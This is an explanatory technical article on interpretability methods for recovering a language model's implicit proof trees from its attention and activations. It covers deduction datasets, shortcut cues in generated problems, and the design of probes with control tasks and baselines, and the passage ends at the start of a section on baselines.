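# Recovering Implicit Proof Trees from a Language Model's Attention and Activations

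## Proof trees and where a transformer could hold one

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given a few statements and a question whose answer follows from them, it will often answer correctly, either after writing out its steps as a chain of thought or immediately. When it answers immediately, any reasoning happens inside the network before the first word of output, so researchers call it implicit reasoning. One way to find out what happens there is to search the network's internal numbers for a proof, meaning particular statements combined in a particular order that lead to the answer. The methods for doing this start from problems with known proofs, read a candidate proof from the model's internals, and compare it with the known one.

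### A proof in two steps

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated large numbers of small deduction problems in plain English, about made-up people with arbitrary attributes. Here is a problem in that style:

1. Erin is cold.
2. Dave is young.
3. If someone is cold then they are rough.
4. If someone is young then they are kind.
5. If someone is rough then they are white.

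Question: Erin is white. True or false?

All five numbered statements are premises, meaning the problem supplies them. Statements 1 and 2 are facts, and the others are rules. The answer is "true", and the proof takes two inference steps. "Erin is cold" and rule 3 give "Erin is rough", which together with rule 5 gives "Erin is white". "Erin is rough" is an intermediate conclusion, since the problem doesn't state it and it has to be derived. Statements 2 and 4 are distractors. Together they imply "Dave is kind", which the proof about Erin doesn't use.

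The proof tree has "Erin is white" at the top, with rule 5 and "Erin is rough" below it. Rule 3 and "Erin is cold" are below "Erin is rough". The tree omits the distractors. A statement's height is its level counted from the facts, so "Erin is cold" has height 0, "Erin is rough" height 1 and "Erin is white" height 2. A rule has the same height as its conclusion, so rule 3 has height 1 and rule 5 height 2. The proof depth, the number of inference steps on the longest path from a fact to the answer, is 2.

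*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides a later dataset that includes proofs along with its questions. Researchers score recovered trees against gold proofs of this kind.

A tree is enough as long as the proof uses each conclusion once. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses a ProofWriter problem that reuses a conclusion. Fiona is cold; cold people are green; green people are young; people who are green and young are smart; smart people are red; people who are green and red are nice. Proving that Fiona is nice requires "Fiona is green" three times, to show that she is young, smart and nice. A tree would have to repeat that conclusion, and everything below it, at each use. It is more natural to draw a graph with a single node for "Fiona is green" and three arrows leaving it. Because a conclusion cannot support itself, no path along the arrows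 returns to its starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

When routes can branch and rejoin, measuring the distance between two statements requires a convention. "Fiona is green" is one step from "Fiona is nice" by the direct arrow and four steps by way of young, smart and red. Zhong and colleagues use the longest route because the direct one relies on a rule that "Fiona is green" cannot satisfy alone. They also measure back from the answer, whereas height counts up from the facts, and the two measures can disagree. In an example from Tafjord and colleagues, Charlie is blue, therefore kind, therefore young, and Charlie is quiet because Charlie is both big and young. "Charlie is big" is a given fact, so its height is 0, but it is only one step from the answer, as is "Charlie is young". In the Erin problem, no fact enters late, so the two measures agree.

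### What a transformer does with the text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer after another. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, also known as an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the revision at layer ℓ as a sum:

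h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any step that combines statement 1 with statement 3 has to use attention.

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every token it can attend to, and converts the results into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the hidden state. If a head at the final token of the Erin problem gives statement 5 a weight of 0.6, 60% of that head's mixture comes from statement 5.

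In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the question comes last, the hidden states over the five premises therefore don't depend on the question. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the next word, here "true" or "false", so all the information the answer depends on has to reach that position.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that such a stack of layers can carry out a proof. They used BERT, an early transformer in which every token has access to the whole text, and problems much like Erin's but with one person. They set the network's parameters by hand instead of training it, so that the first layer parses the text and every later layer applies all the rules whose conditions are already met. With n layers, the construction solves every problem in their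 class that needs at most n − 2 steps. The version they built solved problems of proof depth up to 10 with 100% accuracy.

On the Erin problem, a network working this way would mark Erin as rough in layer 2 and as white in layer 3. It would also mark Dave as kind in layer 2, because it applies every rule it can and checks the question only at the end. So a network that reasons without error may well compute facts outside the gold proof.

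### Where a proof could leave traces

The most obvious place to look is the last token's attention. If the model attends to the premises it needs, some heads might give statements 1, 3 and 5 more weight than the distractors. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li et al., 2023) introduces MechanisticProbe, a method built on this idea. But information can also reach the last token indirectly. The tokens of statement 3 can take in "cold" from statement 1, and the last token can then get the result from statement 3 while giving statement 1 hardly any weight.

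Hidden states at the tokens of each statement are another candidate. After some layers, the vectors over "If someone is cold then they are rough" might carry the information that the proof needs this rule, or that its height is 1. Intermediate conclusions are harder to locate, because a conclusion such as "Erin is rough" has no tokens of its own in the problem. Zhong and colleagues therefore feed the model the problem followed by one statement from the proof, and average the hidden states over that statement's tokens. Because the experimenter supplies the conclusion, a model that can place "Erin is rough" in the proof may not have derived it unprompted.

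Layers also run in sequence, so if "Erin is rough" becomes readable at, say, layer 8 and "Erin is white" only at layer 14, the pattern fits a model that derives the second fact from the first.

### Probes, and their origin in the study of grammar

Researchers usually train a probe to find out what hidden states contain. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states or attention weights. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the most likely label. To probe for height, a researcher would run the model on thousands of problems with gold proofs, collect the hidden states over each premise, train the probe on the known heights and then test it on problems it has not seen. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021),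 the method dates to about 2015, and researchers first used it to study grammatical and semantic properties of words.

A probe may score high by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects which word it is given. In the Erin problem, facts have height 0 and rules have height 1 or more, so a probe can use the word "if" to tell height 0 from the rest without any information about the proof. Belinkov also cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from randomized models. A probe's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the score that the same probe reaches without the information under test.

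The idea of recovering a whole tree comes from work on syntax. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the verb "was" is next to "store" but belongs with "chef". A grammatical tree records this by putting "chef" one link from "was" and "store" four links away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single linear transformation of the hidden states after which the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them. Connecting all the words with the smallest total distance then recovers the tree. They found such a transformation for BERT and ELMo, two early language models, but not for their baselines.

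Hewitt's essay on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, ended by inviting readers to look for other graph structures. Zhong and colleagues applied the method to proofs, replacing words with statements and grammatical links with inference steps. Research on syntax also continues. *Derivational Probing* (2025), for instance, tracks how syntactic trees build up from layer to layer.

### Decodable, used, ordered

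If a probe recovers the entire Erin proof from a model's internals and beats every baseline, the proof is decodable. This doesn't establish that the model uses the proof to produce the answer, or that it computes the steps in the proof's order.

A model can hold decodable information that it does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A model could encode that Erin is rough in its middle layers and still answer "true" because the problem contains many rules. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found evidence of such a gap in grammar, where the quality of the syntax a probe extracts does not explain how well models do on tests of syntax.

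Showing that the model uses the information the probe found requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's input or internals. One can erase that information and see whether the answer changes, or copy in the corresponding hidden state from a run in which Erin was never cold (activation patching). A changed answer is evidence of use if the intervention did not damage other information. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

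Even a model that uses exactly the right premises need not follow the tree. It could join rules 3 and 5 first, into "if someone is cold then they are white", and apply the result to Erin in one step, without ever representing "Erin is rough". Removing statement 1, 3 or 5 would still change the answer, so showing that the premises matter cannot distinguish this model from one that follows the tree step by step. Layer-by-layer probing tests this more directly, but the layer at which a probe first succeeds is where the information becomes easy to read. The model may have computed it earlier in a form the probe could not detect.

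### The rival explanation

A transformer may also answer without constructing a proof, relying instead on surface cues or memory. Clark and colleagues trained transformers that answered their problems with 99% accuracy, but explicitly left open whether the models were reasoning.

Swapping the names in the example's two facts makes Dave cold and Erin young. The problem still contains the same words and rules, but "Erin is white" is now false, because the datasets usually treat anything that cannot be proved as false. A model that relies only on which words occur will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

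Zhang and colleagues found trained models doing something similar. They showed that BERT could in principle solve their problems, then trained it on more than half a million of them, generated in two ways. One method draws facts and rules at random and then works out which attributes are provable. The other first decides which attributes are true and then draws facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every problem in the class, and each problem has two possible answers. A model trained on the first kind scored at least 95.5% at every proof depth on new problems of that kind, but 57.3% on the deepest problems of the second kind. A model trained on the second kind scored at least 99.0% on its own kind, but 53.0% on two-step problems of the first. When a model was trained on both kinds, a slight change to the second method still lowered accuracy on the deepest problems to 55.2%.

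One of these cues is the number of rules. Adding rules can make more attributes provable but never fewer, so the answer is more likely to be "true" in problems with more rules. In the first dataset, the answer was "true" for well over half of the problems with more than 40 rules. This correlation follows from logic itself. A more careful generator can weaken it but will leave other correlations in place.

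These results are from 2022 and concern a small model that is now of historical interest, but the problem remains. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models frequently bypass the chain of steps. In questions about the real world, they may use a remembered association to go straight from the first item to the last, and removing such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. One reason for using made-up people like Erin is that a model has nothing to remember about them.

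*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found internal mechanisms that implement deduction in small transformers. It trained them from scratch on chains of up to five implications, with the intermediate steps written out in the training data. Models trained only on true-or-false answers had much more difficulty learning the intended procedure. Zhang and colleagues had trained BERT only on answers, which allows a network to rely on any cue that predicts them.

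## Choosing deduction problems whose proofs are known

A recovered proof tree can be scored only on problems that have a gold proof to compare it with, and the score means little if the model could have answered them without a proof. Usually a program generates the facts and rules, and a logic solver derives conclusions from them and records the steps as the gold proof.

### Facts and rules from a generator

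Clark and colleagues built their dataset, RuleTaker, this way. Their program randomly generates a theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Some theories describe people's attributes, as in the Erin problem, and others describe relations between animals, such as a cat that chases a dog. The program applies the rules until nothing new follows, discards contradictory theories, and turns the rest into English with a few sentence templates.

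For each theory, the program picks one derived statement at every proof depth up to a limit and asks whether it is true. It also negates a statement of the same depth to make a matching question with the answer "false". It then doubles the number of questions by adding ones about statements that do not follow from the theory, which RuleTaker counts as false. Half of the questions therefore have no proof in the ordinary sense. For example, "Dave is white" is false in the Erin problem only because the search for a proof fails, so there is no tree for a probe to recover.

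Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the theories for ProofWriter because some of RuleTaker's handled negation inconsistently. They annotated every proof of each provable answer and of every other fact the theory implies. The extra proofs are useful because a model may compute facts outside the gold proof, and a researcher can look for those in the hidden states too. ProofWriter also has a version in which unprovable statements count as "unknown" instead of false. In another set, ParaRules, crowd workers reworded the templated sentences, so that "Bob is cold" might become a sentence about Bob crying in the snow. A probe that works on the templated sentences but fails on ParaRules has probably learned features of the templates.

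The number in a ProofWriter set's name is the maximum proof depth, so the depth-5 set contains many shallow questions. Hou and colleagues re-sorted the questions by the depth of each question's own proof and removed those with loops, several annotated proofs or wrong depth labels. Of the 51,182 problems in their cleaned test set, 24,270 need no inference and only 3,521 have a depth of 4 or 5. An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects lookups and single-step proofs.

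Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, wanted problems with exactly one proof. Their generator, PrOntoQA, builds a hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. It states that Fae is a cat and moves up the hierarchy for a chosen number of steps, each of which applies one rule to one fact about Fae. The hierarchy never branches, so the proof is a single chain, and recovering it means finding the right rules and their order. When the answer is "false", the question states the opposite of what the chain proves. True and false questions therefore both have proofs of the same length, whereas RuleTaker's unprovable questions have no proof.

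PrOntoQA's concepts can be real, deliberately wrong or invented. The GPT-3 models that Saparov and He tested in 2022 took wrong turns much less often when the hierarchy agreed with the real world, which suggests that the models were using prior knowledge. Saparov and colleagues later extended the generator to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) uses this version, PrOntoQA-OOD, whose rules include proof by contradiction. Such a proof starts from an assumption that the problem does not state and later drops it, so a tree of premises and intermediate conclusions would need an extra kind of node for the assumption.

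Zhang and colleagues had more control over the size of their problems. Each problem has 5 to 30 attributes from a pool of 150 adjectives and up to four times as many rules. Each rule is a definite Horn clause, in which 1 to 3 conditions jointly imply one conclusion. Sampling uniformly from all such problems does not work, because over 99.99% of them have 30 attributes and 120 rules. Their Rule-Priority (RP) method, which starts from random facts and rules, therefore fixes the numbers of attributes, facts and rules before sampling them.

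Label-Priority (LP), their method that starts from the answers, sorts the attributes into levels and labels each one true or false. Every attribute above the bottom level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and match its label, so a true attribute follows from true ones. The true attributes in the bottom level become the facts. The generator then adds random rules, rejecting any that would make a false attribute provable. LP problems therefore mix layered rules with random ones, while RP problems lack this layered structure.

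The most recent sets of this kind come from Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They generated new RP and LP problems and used a solver to write a derivation for each. When several rules apply at once, the solver takes the first one from left to right. A program can check every step of these derivations, since each step applies a listed rule to facts already proved. However, the order of the steps is partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the solver scans the list. The problems are also strings of symbols instead of English sentences, which suits small models trained from scratch better than existing language models.

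### Science, arithmetic and code

People have to write the proofs for problems in more realistic language. *EntailmentBank*, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators built them from a collection of science and general-knowledge sentences. Each step had to be a conclusion that "a person would typically infer" from the statements directly below it, which is a looser standard than logical proof. According to *METGEN* (2022), a system that generates such trees, the average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps.

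*STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of structured explanations from several domains, and Hou and colleagues took their annotated science questions from it. The counts by depth add up to 1,840, so these appear to be the EntailmentBank trees again. About a quarter have depth 1, and 216 go deeper than 4. The main problem with these trees is that a model may know the answer to a school science question without using the premises. Another annotator might also have divided the same explanation into different steps.

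Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, replaced logical rules with arithmetic. Their generator, iGSM, builds a graph of quantities, such as the number of film studios at a school, in which each quantity depends on up to four others or on a random number. It describes each quantity in one sentence ("equals 12 more than the sum of..."), shuffles the sentences and adds a question about the value of one quantity. The gold solution computes only the quantities needed for the answer. Arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

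Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on these problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. iGSM has at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations, and they used different templates for training and testing. iGSM is well suited to studying which quantities a model has worked out and when. Using probes, they found, for example, that a model had identified the necessary quantities before it wrote anything.

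Some popular benchmarks have no proofs. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract a graph from each worked solution. For TACO, a set of programming problems, they parsed a reference program and linked each statement to the earlier statements it depends on. Such a graph describes one person's solution, and a model may well have solved the problem another way. On GSM8K, their probes generally scored higher than on ProofWriter, but so did baselines that used only the wording of the statements. Zhong and colleagues kept ProofWriter as their main benchmark.

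| Source | Origin of the proof | Size | Proof depth | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker, ProofWriter | Logic solver | Five sets of about 100,000 questions | 0 to 5 | Existing language models; proofs that branch |
| PrOntoQA | The generator itself | Unlimited | Chosen by the user | Single chains; written reasoning |
| EntailmentBank, STREET science questions | Human annotators | 1,840 trees | 1 to more than 4 | Realistic language |
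| iGSM | The generator itself | Unlimited | Up to 32 arithmetic operations in tests | Models trained from scratch |
| RP and LP | Logic solver | 560,000 problems each in 2022; 700,000 for training in 2026 | 0 to 6, and up to 12 in tests | Models trained from scratch; control of shortcuts |

### Why a gold proof need not be the model's proof

A model could combine the two rules of the Erin problem before applying them to Erin. Hou and colleagues raise this possibility for a ProofWriter problem that includes the same fact and two rules among 17 statements. Both derivations are valid, but the gold proof uses "Erin is cold" in its first step, while the alternative uses it in its last.

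A probe for height does not easily tell these cases apart. If a model always combines the rules first, the gold labels still give the fact height 0 and the rules heights 1 and 2, and the model still treats the three statements differently. A probe trained on the gold labels can learn which treatment goes with which label and score well, even though the model never followed the gold order. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may reason correctly on every problem but use different orders on different problems.

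Hou and colleagues dealt with this by dropping every ProofWriter problem deeper than 1, about 30% of the data, because one fact and one rule can be combined in only one way. However, a proof of depth 1 has no intermediate conclusion, so the remaining problems can show whether a model picks out the right fact and rule but not whether it chains two inferences. They did not make the same cut for the science questions, where they also report results at depth 2.

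Even PrOntoQA's single proof is unique only if every step applies a rule to a fact. A reasoner could also validly conclude "Cats are mammals" from "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals", but the gold proofs contain no such steps. Saparov and He called these steps "broadly valid" and counted them separately. They also distinguished steps that skip a stage, such as going from "Fae is a cat" directly to "Fae is a mammal".

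They could do this because their models wrote their reasoning down. Answer accuracy matched proof accuracy poorly when they required every step to follow the gold proof, and better when they accepted proofs that skipped steps. At least in those older models, a right answer often came with an incomplete proof. Implicit reasoning may also skip steps, and there is no written proof to check for this.

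ProofWriter also has some statements that can be proved from different sets of premises. Some of its depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs. Treating one of them as the only gold proof would mark a model wrong for using any of the others. Tafjord and colleagues, who trained a model to write proofs, accepted an exact match with any of the annotated ones. The same scoring works for recovered trees.

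The choice of premises is more certain than their order. Every proof that Erin is white needs statements 1, 3 and 5, and none needs statements 2 and 4. When a problem has this property, a researcher can test whether the model selected the right premises without first deciding how it combined them. Similarly, iGSM's gold solutions may list the steps in any order that respects the dependencies, but the set of necessary quantities stays the same.

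### Shortcuts to the answer

A unique gold proof is of little use if the model can guess the answer. Zhang and colleagues' models learned cues that worked on problems from one generator but not the other. One of those cues was the number of rules. In their RP data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

They tried to remove this cue by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. To keep the dataset the same size, they had to generate ten times as many problems, about 5.6 million. A model trained on the original data then scored 88.3% on balanced problems of depth 6, about 7 points lower than on unbalanced ones, so it had been relying on the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced data scored about 11 points higher on the deepest LP problems, but its 68.1% was still poor, and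 other cues remained.

The average number of conditions per rule is one feature that correlates with the answer. The more conditions a rule has, the less likely it is that all of them hold, so problems with longer rules more often have the answer "false". Several features together can predict the answer better than one alone. Among RP problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5%, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 99.1%. Balancing that last group by discarding problems keeps the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones, or 1.8% in total, so the generator has to produce at least 55 times as many problems as it keeps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody can remove all such features this way.

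Vompa and Tammet edit problems instead of discarding them, giving each problem a partner that looks nearly the same but has the opposite answer. In the Erin problem, one could replace "If someone is cold then they are rough" with "If someone is young then they are rough". This leaves the number of facts, rules and occurrences of "white" unchanged, but Erin is no longer provably white. To make an RP problem unprovable, their program removes facts or rules one at a time and usually adds a replacement, such as a rule with the same conclusion whose conditions don't hold. To make a problem provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion.

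Adding the edited partners greatly weakened the cues. In the original RP data, the number of times the queried attribute occurred in the problem had a correlation of 0.431 with the answer. A positive correlation is expected because an attribute that appears more often tends to be the conclusion of more rules, and so has more ways of being proved. The correlation was −0.298 among the edited partners and 0.078 in the combined data. For the number of rules, the correlation fell from 0.277 to 0.019. The strongest remaining cue was the number of rules that conclude the queried attribute, whose correlation fell from 0.486 to 0.131.

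These correlations shrink because the partners have opposite correlations that offset them, but both halves of the data still contain cues. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network that can distinguish original problems from edited ones could use a different cue for each.

Balanced data alone also didn't teach deduction. They trained some models to answer directly and others to learn the written derivation as well. On LP problems within the training range of size and depth, the edited partners raised direct accuracy by 7.1 percentage points (±3.0) for models that also learned the derivations, but had no detectable effect on the other models (−0.6 ± 7.8). They explain this by suggesting that removing the shortcuts can leave a model with nothing it can learn from.

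### Depth when there is no proof

Deep proofs are rare in random problems. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of RP problems falls exponentially as proof depth increases, even when they all have the same number of attributes, facts and rules. An unbalanced dataset therefore consists mostly of lookups, and a model can score well without chaining any inferences. Generating many problems and keeping equal numbers at each depth solves this for provable questions.

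The depth of an unprovable question depends on how depth is defined. In the Erin problem, "Erin is kind" has depth 1 if we search backward from the question. Kindness requires being young, and no fact or rule makes Erin young, so the search fails after one step. The same question has depth 2 if we work forward from the facts. The first round gives "Erin is rough" and "Dave is kind", the second gives "Erin is white", and nothing new follows after that.

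Zhang and colleagues balanced their unprovable problems by the backward measure. Vompa and Tammet showed that this leaves most unprovable RP problems shallow by the forward measure, while the provable ones are spread evenly across depths. This creates another shortcut, because if deduction from the facts keeps producing new conclusions for five rounds, the answer is probably "true", whether or not any of those conclusions is relevant to the question.

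For probing, this confusion is a more serious problem than a few points of accuracy. A probe meant to detect how many steps a model has completed could partly be detecting whether the answer is "true", because the two are correlated in the data. Balancing only one kind of problem cannot separate them, so Vompa and Tammet generated 50,000 problems for every combination of answer and forward depth from 0 to 6. Saparov and colleagues also used balanced data to study graph search.

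### A checklist

A dataset for recovering proofs should meet these conditions:

- Each problem has one proof under a stated set of inference rules. If there are several, compare the recovered tree with all of them and take the best match. Do the same for the baseline, since even a random tree is more likely to match one of 3,000 proofs than a single one.
- There are enough distractors, and they resemble the premises that the proof needs. Some of Hou and colleagues' depth-1 problems have only two statements, both necessary, so there is nothing to select. In one PrOntoQA example, only a single sentence mentions being herbivorous, and a model could answer the question by finding it. Saparov and He add distractors to prevent this.
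- Provable and unprovable problems are equally common at every depth, counted in forward rounds.
- The premises come in random order. The Erin problem lists its facts first and its rules in the order of the proof, so a probe could read a statement's height from its position. Shuffling has a side effect in models whose tokens see only earlier text, because a rule that comes before its fact cannot take in that fact. When Vompa and Tammet let every token see the whole problem, direct accuracy on LP problems rose by 8.4 points (±7.1). It is worth recording the order of each problem and checking whether the results depend on it.
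- The names are invented, or the rules are arbitrary enough that nothing the model remembers would help.
- The test includes depths that the training data did not. Clark and colleagues' model trained up to depth 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5, while the one trained up to depth 2 scored 37.2%. Ye and colleagues trained on up to 15 operations and tested on 20 to 23. Held-out depths are not sufficient, however. Zhang and colleagues' models failed at depths they had trained on, when only the generator had changed, so the test should include problems from a second generator as well.

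## Designing the probe and its baselines

A probe that reads a model's entire internal state and can learn any function could recover the Erin proof from a model that does no reasoning, because the hidden states contain the words of the problem and the proof follows from those words. Designing a probe largely means preventing this by limiting what the probe reads and what it can learn, then measuring how well a probe could score without the model's reasoning.

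### What to read

A model with L layers and H heads per layer produces L × H × T² attention weights for a problem of T tokens. In LLaMA-7B, one of the models Hou and colleagues studied, a 100-token problem produces about ten million. They kept only the last token's attention weights on the others, because the answer comes from that position, and averaged them over the heads. They then merged each statement's tokens into one value and dropped the layers the model could do without. For ProofWriter this left 19 of 32 layers, so each premise in a problem like Erin's is represented by 19 numbers. But averaging hides any single head that follows the proof while the others do something else.

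A researcher who probes hidden states has to choose which token and layer to read. The hidden states over the premises don't depend on a question that comes after them, so a probe for whether the proof needs a premise has to read tokens after the question, unless the researcher puts the question first.

A probe trained on one layer often fails on the next because each layer transforms the vectors, so researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. Vompa and Tammet found that rotating the vectors back into the coordinates of the input recovers much of what seems lost.

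Reporting only the best of 32 layers inflates the probe's score, since the best of 32 noisy results is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that can decide not to act, avoids this with nested cross-validation, choosing the layer within the training data and scoring the probe on examples not used to choose it. Baselines that have layers should go through the same selection.

### What to predict

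In the Erin problem, a probe could predict any of these:

- whether the proof needs a premise (yes for statements 1, 3 and 5)
- the height of a statement (0 for "Erin is cold", 2 for rule 5)
- the distance between two statements (2 from "Erin is cold" to "Erin is white")
- whether two statements have a direct link ("Erin is cold" and "Erin is rough" do)

Hou and colleagues combined the first two, using one classifier to pick out the needed statements and another to assign them heights. The two outputs determine the tree only if each height above 0 has a single conclusion. If two conclusions at height 1 support two different conclusions at height 2, the heights don't show which supports which.

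Distances and links can represent such branching. For both, Zhong and colleagues subtract one statement's vector from the other's and give the probe the absolute values of the differences. These values are the same in either order, so the probe can detect a link but not its direction. The direction has to come from a separate prediction of each statement's level in the proof. Two statements in separate branches have no path between them, so their distance is undefined, and Zhong and colleagues exclude such pairs when training and scoring the distance probe.

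A probe can treat levels in the proof tree as categories, numbers or a ranking. Zhong and colleagues tried all three, and categories did worst at identifying the final answer. A classifier trained on levels 0 to 3 also cannot output 4, so it cannot be tested on deeper proofs.

### How powerful the probe may be

The usual options are a linear map, a small neural network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training examples. More powerful probes can find information in more complicated forms, but they can also learn to compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model.

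Suppose a neural network probe receives the vectors of all five premises in the Erin problem before the model's first layer, when they contain little more than the words. With enough training problems, it could learn to match "cold" in statement 1 with "cold" in statement 3, and "rough" in statement 3 with "rough" in statement 5. It would then output a perfect tree even though the model had deduced nothing. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

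Restricting the probe's input helps as much as restricting its form. If the probe receives one statement's vector at a time, it can detect a connection to another statement only if the model has already encoded that connection in the vector. A probe that receives two statements can match their words itself.

Zhong and colleagues use the simplest linear probe, which projects each vector onto a single direction. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for tree structures in hidden states after reducing the states to their main components. Keeping more components improved the fit only up to about 50. Hou and colleagues chose nearest neighbours because it has no parameters to train, but it stores the whole training set, so it can memorise.

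### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging, the probe predicts from a word's hidden state which of 45 categories, such as noun or verb, the word belongs to. Their control task uses the same words and labels but gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

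A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on the second layer of the language model ELMo (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower on the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied far more on recognising individual words.

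Control tasks need some adaptation for proofs, since Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one example. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of thought will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

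A researcher could build a control for heights by shuffling them among the rules of a problem and leaving the facts at 0. A probe can partly solve this control by detecting the word "if", which appears in rules but not in facts. Any amount by which the real probe outscores the control reflects the order of the rules in the proof.

Selectivity measures memorisation, but a probe too small to memorise thousands of statements might still learn to match "cold" with "cold". To check for this, one can train the same probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. If the probe recovers the proof from those vectors, it is doing the deduction itself.

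### The case against simple probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction error is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, one should always use the strongest probe available, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding the answer.

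They then showed that this definition makes the original question trivial. Two different texts almost never produce identical hidden states, so the text can in principle be recovered from them. The hidden states together therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Since the text of the Erin problem determines its proof, the hidden states of any such network also determine the proof, however badly the network reasons. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, and left open how to measure that.

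*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A complicated probe therefore helps only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description takes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels, since the representation may itself make them easy to learn. The paper tests a probe that uses a trained prompt in place of a classifier. This probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

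A linear probe can miss information that is present. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts from hidden states whether a model will answer correctly. On one task a small network scored 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64, but on another the network lost more accuracy than the linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear probe can miss information because a model may represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. In theory, when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one needs about 20,000, while a typical hidden state has about 4,000.

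A linear probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two underlying variables and passed it through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly.

For proof trees, it makes sense to report both a linear probe and a small network, each with its own controls. If the linear probe succeeds and its controls fail, the information is present in an easily readable form. If only the network succeeds, and it also does well on the control task, the result is weak evidence that the model represents the tree.

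### Baselines

The usual baselines each test a different explanation for a high score.

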